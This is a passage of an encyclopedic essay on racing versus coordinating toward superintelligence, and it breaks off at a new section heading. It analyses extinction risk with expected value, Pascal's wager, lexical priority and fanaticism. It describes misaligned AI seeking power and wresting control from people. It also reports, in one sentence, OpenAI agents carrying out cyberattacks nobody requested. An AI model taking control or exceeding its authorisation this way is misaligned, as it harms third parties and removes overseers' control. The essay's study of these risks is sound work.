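# Racing or coordinating on superintelligence when misalignment carries some chance of extinction

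## The choice and the argument

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but many leading AI companies say they aim to, and people in the United States now commonly describe the work as a race with China. Companies and governments that expect ASI can either race to have it before their rivals do or coordinate with those rivals to hold it back. ASI might escape human control, and some researchers think it could then cause human extinction. According to one argument, the rivals should coordinate if there is any chance at all that ASI kills everyone, because that chance outweighs whatever a winner might gain.

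### Racing, coordinating and what could go wrong

Racing means developing ASI as fast as possible to get it before a rival, and accepting less safety work as a result. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. President Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite both and add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see three dangers in a race, which are that a country may lose it, that it may cause a war, and that humanity may lose control of AI. The argument from extinction relies only on the loss of control, so it is narrower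 than the full case against racing.

Much of this literature is about AGI, on the assumption that ASI could follow soon after. Racers hope either will give them a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever has sole control of it gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who has that control, and that some other party is racing or soon will be. Without the last assumption, there is no reason to hurry. A government that accepts all four has reason to avoid rules that would slow its own developers and to slow its competitors where it can.

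Coordinating means agreeing with rivals to pause, slow or jointly control the development of ASI. Possible measures range from an outright prohibition to a shared limit on the pace of development, and some require more of the parties than others. A full halt would require global coordination among all the relevant companies and governments, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Attempts to coordinate can also fail.

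A misaligned AI system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or humanity want. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals may learn to seek them even if it doesn't hate anyone. If it is far more capable than people, it may take control away from them. This could end in extinction, the death of every human being. People might also survive with no say over their future, or a failure might kill many people and leave the rest to recover. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic at 100 million deaths or more, a little over one percent of the people now alive.

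In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of human control. They note that median forecasts of total extinction are often around 5 percent. Multiplying the badness of extinction by the 15 percent figure therefore overstates the danger by a factor of about three.

That multiplication is the calculation of an expected value: the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a country is sure to win the race provided the race does not end in extinction. Call the payoff of winning W and set it at 10; call the size of the loss from extinction D and set it at 1,000. Both figures take as their zero the outcome in which nobody builds ASI. If the probability of extinction when the parties race, p_R, is 2 percent, the expected value of racing is

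0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 9.8 − 20 = −10.2.

An agreement that reliably prevented ASI from being built would score zero, so coordinating is better. If p_R is only 0.5%, racing scores 9.95 − 5 = +4.95 and is better. The units are arbitrary, and the example is optimistic about both options because it assumes that the racer is certain to win and that the treaty never fails.

### The argument in six steps

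Public statements mostly contain pieces of the argument. In full it runs as follows.

1. Extinction is worse than any gain from winning is good, by an unlimited or at least an enormous factor.
2. The probability that misaligned ASI causes extinction is above zero.
3. Racing carries that risk, and coordinating avoids or lowers it.
4. Coordinating gives up nothing of comparable size.
5. So everyone should coordinate, in the sense that this is best for all of them together.
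6. So each party should coordinate.

Premise 1 contains two claims of different strength. "Treating extinction as an infinite loss" covers the claim that the loss is unlimited, and "Treating extinction as a very large finite loss" covers the weaker claim that it is enormous. Premise 2 is a weak claim, perhaps too weak, because most decisions need an actual probability and the available estimates differ widely. "Deciding when the probability is disputed or unknown" addresses this problem.

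Premise 3 compares p_R with p_C, the probability of extinction if the parties try to coordinate. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, supports the premise with the simple argument that safety work takes time, and that without enough of it at each stage of development, the next stage may be fatal. But a treaty that collapses, or that only the careful developers obey, might provide no useful time for this work. The section "How racing and coordinating change the chance of extinction" compares the two probabilities.

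Critics attack premise 4 on two grounds. Some argue that delay would deprive people of cures and years of life ("What delay costs people alive today"). Others focus on L, the payoff of losing a race that ends without catastrophe, and argue that defeat by a hostile power could itself be ruinous ("Losing to a rival as a catastrophe of its own").

The step from 5 to 6 is probably the most contested part, though it looks like a formality. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI, gives nearly the whole argument in one sentence: the astronomical loss from an unsafe system outweighs even enormous competitive gains, "making the race irrational for all participants". The phrase could mean that racing leaves the participants worse off as a group, which is step 5, or that each participant does worse by choosing to race, which is step 6. The paper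 grants that a party convinced it will win might rationally prefer the race, but replies that no party can know this beforehand and that a winner who has hurried faces the same loss of control as everybody else. That reply makes racing less attractive but does not yet show that a party should hold back while its rival goes ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the moral question of whether a nation's victory would be better for the world from the question of whether racing serves that nation's own interests. They address the second question and argue that racing is in no one's interest, not even the likely winner's. "What each rival should do in a single decision" and "What rivals do as the race unfolds" are about this step in their argument.

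### Calls to ban, to pace and to press on

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, take the starkest view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and thought its case was far from proven. Someone who accepts that case hardly needs premise 1. If p_R were 95 percent, racing in the example above would have a negative expected value even if extinction were only a tenth as bad as winning is good. The claim that the stakes are astronomical matters mainly for people who think p_R is low.

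A wider coalition wants a conditional ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". The statement launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025) and now has more than 71,000 signatories, ranging from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon. It lists extinction last among its concerns, after economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and control, so signing it does not commit anyone to the argument above. It also sets no threshold for how small a risk would count as safe.

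More than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including senior executives, have asked for something milder. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research, meaning AI that does the work of building better AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the letter as a request for help in building the tools for a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, prints the full text and stresses how limited the request is. The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they do say that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

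Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a signatory, went further two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

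Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company, moves on to common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He rejects premise 4. He writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, so he wants to slow the race rather than stop it. His second essay sets out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz (2026) discussed that essay on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

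According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support for pacing. Some critics suspect that government limits would mainly protect these incumbents. The more common objection is that a rival would press ahead anyway. Fudenberg and Koh find versions of it in the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks the survival of the free world is at stake. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, raised the same objection to the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to ASI with over $53 billion of investment, and warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel et al.).

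People who give this answer may still think the danger is large. Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of civilization, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* attributes his part in the race to a belief that it would happen without him. He can accept premises 1 and 2 in full and still race. As an objection, though, the answer works best against one party stopping alone. Most of Amodei's plan calls for restraint by several parties at once, and the letter asks only for the tools that would make such joint restraint possible. To object to joint restraint, the critic has to show that a rival would refuse to join, or would join and cheat. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described the laboratories as being in a prisoner's dilemma, though whether that is the right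 game is disputed. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

### Any chance at all, or a few percent

The argument has a strong version and a moderate one. In the strong version, any chance of extinction above zero is enough to rule out racing, so nobody has to estimate the probability. In the moderate version, a chance of a few percent is enough, given the stakes. Someone who put the chance at one in a billion could accept the moderate version and keep racing.

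Soares's complaint about the pacing letter is a clear example of the moderate version. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilization or one above 90 percent, and that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, it would close at once. His argument requires only the low end of the range. The analogy leaves out competition, however, since closing a bridge does not prompt another town to open a more dangerous one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar argument. He supports the *Statement on Superintelligence* because ASI has, by its developers' own account, a "significant chance" of causing extinction (quoted in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

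Bengio's position is harder to classify. In an interview reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, he said that catastrophes such as extinction are so bad that "even if there was only a 1% chance it could happen ...". If he means 1 percent as a threshold, whether it is the right one depends on how bad extinction is relative to winning. In the example above, a probability of 1 percent gives racing an expected value of 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, nearly a tie, and if D were half as large, racing would come out well ahead. But he may mean any chance, however small. He leans that way in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he says that risks such as extinction deserve special attention "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". In the interview he also applied the 1 percent rule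 to the destruction of democracy. That is awkward for an opponent of racing, since many racers expect democracy to be destroyed if China wins.

Other statements leave out the probability of extinction. Axios, in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that racing "at all costs" is absurd once one understands how serious the stakes are. This sounds like the strong version because it mentions only the stakes, but someone who favours racing despite considerable risk could agree with it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it, and their companies continued developing AI.

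The shift from one version to the other matters because evidence for the moderate version does not support the strong one. As long as D is finite, racing has the higher expected value below some threshold probability, which is just under 1 percent with the figures used above. A larger D lowers that threshold but never to zero. Expected value rules out racing at every probability above zero only if the loss is infinite, and a few writers have been willing to assume that it is. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* calls the destruction of humanity by AI "a catastrophe of perhaps infinite loss".

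## Treating extinction as an infinite loss

The phrase comes from the philosopher Derek Leben, whose 2020 essay in Philosophy Now applies Pascal's wager to AI. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that people should believe in God even without proof that God exists, because belief is a bet with an infinite prize. Leben treats the creation of advanced AI as a bet with an infinite loss.

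### From Pascal's table to Leben's

In Pascal's problem a person can wager for God, by taking steps to believe, or wager against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the payoffs in a table like this one, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite numbers:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Let p be the probability that God exists. Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, and adding a finite number to it changes nothing. So the expected values are

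wager for God: p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞

wager against God: p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃ = a finite number.

The argument gives the same result whether p, the probability that God exists, is one half or one in a billion. It therefore applies even to someone who thinks God very unlikely, but not to an atheist who sets p at exactly zero.

Leben uses the same structure, but with an infinite loss instead of an infinite gain. His premises are that a plausible chance of infinite loss outweighs any finite expected benefit, that it would be an infinite loss if AI destroyed humanity, and that there is a plausible chance of this happening. He concludes that the risks of AI outweigh its potential benefits, and he finds every premise "extremely credible".

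Leben adds the word "plausible" to Pascal's argument. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a German chemist sued to stop it, arguing that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none called it impossible. Leben wants to condemn AI without also condemning the collider, so he ignores any risk below a plausibility threshold. He doesn't say where the threshold lies, and it can't be derived from the arithmetic, since a trillionth of an infinite loss is still infinite.

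Leben compares creating AI with not creating it. To apply his argument to rivals, take the earlier example, in which the payoff of winning is 10 and p_R is 2 percent, and make the loss from extinction infinite. The expected value of racing is then

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × ∞ = −∞.

An agreement that was certain to prevent both ASI and extinction would score zero, so coordinating would be better than racing even if p_R were one in a billion. This is the strong version's conclusion, but it holds only if the agreement cannot fail.

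### When every option scores minus infinity

Suppose instead that the agreement has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down and ending in extinction. Coordinating then has an expected value of 0.999999 × 0 − 0.000001 × ∞, which is also −∞. Tossing a coin to decide between racing and coordinating also has an expected value of −∞. Racing is 20,000 times as likely as coordinating to cause extinction, yet the calculation rates them as equally bad.

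Pascal's own argument has a similar fault. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) developed points made by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff to argue that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Many earlier critics had disputed the premises but accepted that the conclusion follows from them. Someone could toss a fair coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected value of this plan is half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is infinity, the same as for wagering for God outright. Plans like this, called mixed strategies, still have infinite expected value if the person will believe only if a die lands on six or a lottery ticket wins. Hájek adds that anyone who ignores the wager and goes for a beer still has some chance of ending up a believer, so having a beer also has infinite expected value.

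In Pascal's case, where the prize is infinite, deciding by coin toss scores as well as choosing the best option, but in the AI case, where the loss is infinite, it scores as badly as choosing the worst. If coordinating carried no risk of extinction, it would therefore be the only choice with a finite score, and the coin-toss objection would not defeat it. But Hájek's remark about the beer applies to coordinating too. Signing a treaty has some chance of ending in the race it was meant to prevent, so its expected loss is also infinite. Hájek cites a principle, accepted by many authors, that a rational person gives zero probability only to contradictions. Anyone who uses it to show that p_R must be above zero has to grant the same about p_C, since a failed treaty is no contradiction either.

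Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* illustrates the fault with a doctor who can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs, whose chances of killing the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously give the last one. But if death counts as an infinite loss, all three drugs have an expected value of −∞, and the doctor has no reason to prefer any of them.

Monton's 2011 defence of Pascal's wager, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doesn't work for ASI. Monton points out that a person whose coin lands tails has the same reason to toss again, so sooner or later it lands heads and the person wagers for God. With ASI, the irreversible result is the one to be avoided. Rivals can toss again after holding back but not after building a fatal system, so repeated tossing would lead them to build one.

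### Leben's reversal

After setting out the case against AI, Leben asks whether humanity might also die out without it. He takes the idea from Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question", in which people settle the universe with the help of AI and face only the universe's eventual heat death. If humanity cannot survive the threats ahead without superintelligent AI, then never building it would also lead to extinction. Leben calls extinction caused by AI "Catastrophe α" and extinction for lack of AI "Catastrophe β". He puts β well above his plausibility threshold, though he admits that this is only a personal judgement. He argues that the two infinite losses then "cancel each other out", so the decision depends on the finite gains. Since those include an end to poverty, disease and warfare, he concludes that humanity should build AI.

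But infinite losses don't cancel in this way. To find how much better one option is than the other, Leben would have to subtract −∞ from −∞, and Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, follows the usual practice of leaving such differences undefined. Setting the result to zero leads to a contradiction, because adding 10 to −∞ leaves it unchanged, and so the same subtraction would also have to give 10. The finite gains can't break a tie either, because each option's score of −∞ already includes them. Leben's case against AI relied on infinite losses outweighing any finite benefits, so he can't use those benefits to choose between two options that both carry an infinite loss.

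Leben may have a different procedure in mind, in which we compare the chances of extinction first and consider the finite gains only if those chances are equal. That is a sensible rule, but under it α and β cancel only when they are equally probable, and he requires only that both catastrophes be plausible. If creating AI carried a 10 percent chance of extinction and never creating it carried a 6 percent chance, the rule would favor never creating it, whatever the finite gains.

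Catastrophe β is also a weaker objection to coordinating than to giving up ASI for good. If rivals agree to wait 20 years, the delay adds only the risk of an extinction that earlier ASI would have prevented. That risk belongs in p_C, along with the risk that the agreement collapses.

Pascal's argument faces the same difficulty, known as the many-gods objection. Denis Diderot wrote in 1746 that "an Imam could reason just as well this way", and the same goes for any religion that promises infinite rewards. Leben calls this objection extremely effective against Pascal but sets it aside as irrelevant to AI. However, his Catastrophe β plays the same role as a second god, because it puts an infinite stake on the opposite side.

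One common answer is to choose the god who is most likely to exist. George Schlesinger proposed this as an extra principle for cases where all the expected values are infinite, and Bartha agrees that the options remain tied only if the probabilities are equal. The corresponding advice for AI is to choose whichever course is less likely to end in extinction. That requires adding up the probabilities of every route to extinction under each course, including a war over the treaty or an asteroid that ASI could have deflected.

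### Two ways to repair the comparison

Bartha builds Schlesinger's principle into decision theory with ratios he calls relative utilities. The utility of A relative to B is the distance from some base-point up to A, divided by the distance from the same base-point up to B. If the base-point is worth 0, A is worth 5 and B is worth 10, the ratio is 0.5. A is infinitely better than B if a person would give up B for any chance of A, however small, even though losing the gamble would leave them with the base-point.

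We can score outcomes relative to extinction, with extinction at 0 and winning the race, the best outcome, at 1. Someone who regards extinction as an infinite loss would not trade a world without ASI for any gamble between winning and extinction, even one with a 99.9999 percent chance of winning. On this scale, the world without ASI therefore also scores 1, and the expected score of each option is the probability that humanity survives. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent from racing (p_R) and 6 percent from coordinating (p_C), racing scores 0.90, coordinating scores 0.94 and a coin toss between them scores 0.92, so the options no longer tie.

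Bartha tests relative utilities on the case of a traveller facing a robber who may be a killer. The traveller could be murdered brutally if he runs away or gently if he cooperates, so both options have an expected utility of −∞ if murder is an infinite loss. Under relative utilities, running away is better because a murderous robber might be too slow to catch the traveller.

Lexical priority is a simpler repair. It ranks options as a dictionary ranks words, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same. Hájek proposes a version of Pascal's wager in which heavenly value comes first and earthly value only breaks ties. Other philosophers have used the same structure to state the precautionary principle, as Stefánsson (2024) explains in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*. Applied to ASI, the rule is to choose the option with the lowest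 probability of extinction and to compare everything else only if those probabilities are equal. With the figures just used, racing has a 10 percent chance of extinction and an expected finite gain of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Coordinating has a 6 percent chance and a finite gain of 0. The rule favours coordinating because its chance of extinction is lower, regardless of the finite gains.

| p_R | p_C | Expected value with an infinite loss | Relative utility of racing and coordinating | Lexical priority |
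|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | Coordinate | 0.98 and 1.00 | Coordinate |
| 10% | 6% | Tie | 0.90 and 0.94 | Coordinate |
| 6% | 10% | Tie | 0.94 and 0.90 | Race |
| 6% | 6% | Tie | 0.94 and 0.94 | Race, for the finite gain |

The repaired rules sometimes favour racing, even though p_R is above zero in every row, because they depend on whether p_R is larger than p_C. A government might fear that a treaty would restrain careful developers while reckless ones continued. It could then consistently regard extinction as an infinite loss and still race. Advocates of coordination no longer need to know how large either probability is, but they do need to show that p_R is larger, which is premise 3 of the argument.

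If they can show it, that settles the argument in their favor. Delayed cures and defeat by a hostile power are finite losses on this view, so they count only if they change the chance of extinction or if that chance is the same for racing and coordinating. Giving extinction lexical priority therefore overrides the objections to premise 4, regardless of their merit.

Hájek objects that repairs of this kind allow for something better than salvation, which Pascal could not accept. This objection isn't a problem here, because the case for coordinating doesn't require extinction to be the worst thing conceivable.

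A more serious difficulty is that the word "infinite" does not independently support the conclusion. On Bartha's definition, calling salvation infinitely valuable already means preferring any chance of it to any earthly prize. He concedes that Pascal's argument has no force for people without that preference. Similarly, calling extinction an infinite loss already means refusing any added chance of it for any finite gain, which is the conclusion the strong version was meant to prove. If someone would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction in return for a cure for cancer, the argument gives them no reason to change their mind.

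Supporters could try to justify treating extinction as an infinite loss by arguing that it would destroy an endless human future. Stefánsson assumes that the loss is finite and quotes the philosopher John Broome: "We are a finite species living on a finite planet." The part about the planet could be disputed, since humans might someday settle others.

### What lexical priority implies for small risks

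Few people live as though the smallest increase in the chance of extinction outweighed everything else. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who gives one consideration absolute priority must choose among three bad policies towards risk. Zero tolerance applies the priority at every probability above zero. Maximal tolerance applies it only when the bad outcome is certain, so the priority almost never affects a decision. The third policy sets a probability threshold above which the priority applies.

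Zero tolerance for extinction risk is far too demanding. Huemer finds that if artistic masterpieces had absolute priority over lesser goods, all charitable money would have to go to training artists and none to relieving poverty. Giving absolute priority to preventing extinction has much the same result. If a better asteroid survey lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion and a new hospital did not, a government would have to fund the survey instead of the hospital, however many patients died. A foreign holiday would be wrong if it even slightly raised the chance of a pandemic that killed everyone. These are extreme cases of fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a large enough gain or loss outweighs any modest gain or loss that is certain.

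Stefánsson thinks CERN, the physics laboratory, was right to go ahead with the collider, but he doubts that anyone could justifiably have been 100 percent certain it was safe. If cancelling it had carried no risk, giving lexical priority to avoiding extinction would have required CERN to do so, however much physicists could have learned from it. The rule is even harder to apply in practice, because cancelling the experiment might also have slightly raised the chance of extinction, for example by delaying a discovery that would one day save humanity. CERN would then have had to compare two minute probabilities, and nobody could have worked out which was larger.

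Leben's plausibility threshold is meant to prevent such results, but a threshold can permit two actions individually and forbid them together. If the limit is a 1 percent chance of extinction, and two companies each plan a training run with an independent 0.6 percent chance, each run is permissible whether or not the other goes ahead. Together they carry a chance of 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2 percent, so the pair is forbidden. Huemer objects to risk thresholds in general for this reason, and the flaw is a problem for a rule meant to govern a race, where the danger comes from several developers at once.

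A sharp threshold also gives enormous weight to trivial changes in opinion. In Stefánsson's version of the collider case, one more dissenting professor might push the estimated risk over the limit, and no benefit could then justify the experiment. A vague threshold creates a different problem. He imagines God offering a government a richer economy in return for a tiny added chance of extinction, then repeating the offer many times. Each new offer looks better than the one before because the extra risk is negligible. But the last offer carries a risk that is clearly too high, so the government prefers the first offer to the last, and its preferences form a cycle.

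According to Stefánsson, the main defence that the lexical rule's proponents offer is that it faithfully describes how precautionary reasoning works in practice. They also argue that it can be a good enough approximation when probabilities and values are too uncertain for a full calculation. How close the approximation is depends on the gap between p_R and p_C. Take the earlier example, with a finite loss of 1,000 and a prize of 10. If p_R is 10 percent and p_C is 6 percent, racing has an expected value of 9 − 100 = −91 and coordinating has one of −60, so the finite calculation agrees with the lexical rule. If p_R is 2.5 percent and p_C is 2 percent, racing has an expected value of 9.75 − 25 = −15.25 and coordinating has one of −20, so the finite calculation favours racing while the lexical rule still favours coordinating. With these payoffs, the two methods disagree when racing adds less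 than about one percentage point to the chance of extinction.

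## Treating extinction as a very large finite loss

If the loss from extinction, D, is finite, ordinary expected value can rank racing and coordinating without lexical priority or any other modification. The ranking depends on how large D is compared with the prize, and most of the dispute is about what could make D very large.

### The break-even difference

Suppose, as before, that the racer is sure to win unless the race ends in extinction. Suppose also that an agreement either holds, leaving a world without ASI worth 0, or fails and ends in extinction. The expected values are

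racing: (1 − p_R) × W − p_R × D

coordinating: −p_C × D.

Coordinating is therefore better when

(p_R − p_C) × D > (1 − p_R) × W.

The left side is the expected loss that racing adds, and the right side is what racing would otherwise gain. Dividing that gain by D gives the break-even difference, the largest increase in the chance of extinction that the prize can justify. With W at 10, D at 1,000 and p_R at 10 percent, the gain is 9 and the break-even difference is 0.9 percentage points. If D is a million, it is 0.0009 points. A larger D shrinks the difference, but never to zero. A fuller calculation would include L, the payoff of losing, on both sides, because a racer can lose and a party to a treaty can be cheated.

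If coordinating removes the risk entirely, racing is better only when p_R is below W / (W + D). That threshold is 50 percent if extinction is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Someone who puts p_R at 10 percent can therefore reject racing on the modest assumption that extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, while someone who puts it at one in a billion would have to think extinction is about a billion times as bad.

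### Where a huge D comes from

The deaths of eight billion people would be a far greater loss than any in history, but philosophers who call the stakes astronomical are mostly counting people who don't exist yet. Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. In his view, the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild a civilisation that might last a billion years.

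Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) quotes this passage and estimates how many future lives are at stake. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, it has room for 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. If a safe win in the race were worth a billion lives, the break-even difference would be 10⁹ / 10¹⁶, or one in ten million.

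Bostrom considers 10¹⁶ lives a conservative estimate because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both raises it to 10⁵² lives. Even if that figure has only a 1 percent chance of being right, he concludes, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually give 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰, which is ten billion times larger, but the error doesn't affect his argument.

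A decade earlier, Bostrom had used similar numbers to compare speed with safety. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he estimated that each century of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies forgoes about 10³⁸ lives. He still valued a reduction in risk of one percentage point at more than 10 million years of delay, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay loses only a small fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is worth the same, waiting 10 million years loses 1 percent of it. On the same assumption, a ten-year pause loses 10⁻⁸ of the future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

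Bostrom turned this into a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Following maxipok in practice is much like giving extinction lexical priority, though Bostrom doesn't claim that the rule is absolute and recommends it only to people acting for the good of humanity as a whole. Existential catastrophe, as he defines it, also includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the most advanced technology possible. A permanent ban on ASI might therefore count as an existential catastrophe, and so might a race that avoided extinction but left a permanent tyranny in charge. This means someone who follows maxipok can't choose between racing and coordinating by comparing p_R with p_C alone.

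All these numbers assume that the value of lives adds up and that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. Many people reject the idea that it is good to create additional happy people. A person-affecting view counts only effects on those who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He judged that preventing it would be a very important concern but not a completely dominating one. Speed also matters more on this view, because existing people are ageing. The section "What delay costs people alive today" covers Bostrom's 2026 paper on this subject.

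### Pascal's mugging and tiny probabilities

Once D is large enough, almost any probability of extinction is enough to decide an expected-value calculation. Bostrom's short dialogue "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) is the best-known illustration of the trouble this causes. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with a far greater reward. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger will keep his word, he only has to be promised more than a trillion times what the wallet holds, and a person who maximises expected value will hand it over. Opponents and supporters of a technology could use the same tactic by describing ever larger futures that it might destroy or create.

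Estimates at such tiny odds are also likely to be wrong. Ozy Brennan, in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, notes that anyone who takes a one-in-a-sextillion chance seriously must also consider whether extinction would make way for a species of blissful, virtuous crabs. People often overestimate the value of the option that looks best. This is called the optimizer's curse, and the error tends to be largest for the most speculative options.

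The obvious response, to stop chasing tiny probabilities, has a drawback, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

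Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every trade reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. Someone who stops at some point is timid, because from then on no increase in the payoff makes up for a 0.1 percent lower chance of getting it. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. That means giving up the transitivity of "better than", which few philosophers want to do. Beckstead and Thomas add that the same trilemma arises for losses, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness.

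Wilkinson accepts the fanatical answer in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). In his main example, $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. A fanatic funds the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is absurd, but he distrusts it. In one study, many people rated an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm as no worse than a risk-free one. If people treat even 1 percent as zero, their reaction to much smaller probabilities is weak evidence about how to handle them.

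The philosopher Bradley Monton disagrees and would ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Part of his case, as Wilkinson reports it, is that we live only once, and a gamble with a good average is no use to someone who will never repeat it often enough to see that average. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and over enough decisions even fanatical gambles turn out well overall. That reply is fair for charitable donations but much less convincing for a race to ASI, because humanity can't average one extinction against many successes.

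Ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below a threshold has a more technical flaw, which Beckstead and Thomas consider fatal to the usual formulation. Anyone can split an outcome into finer versions until each is improbable enough to ignore. A 10 percent chance of extinction becomes millions of tiny chances if we treat extinction on each day, by each method, as a separate outcome. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and giving almost no weight to the extreme ends of the ranking. With a cut-off of one in a million, the repaired rule disregards a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction but gives full weight to a 10 percent chance, however finely we divide it.

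### How long humanity would last anyway

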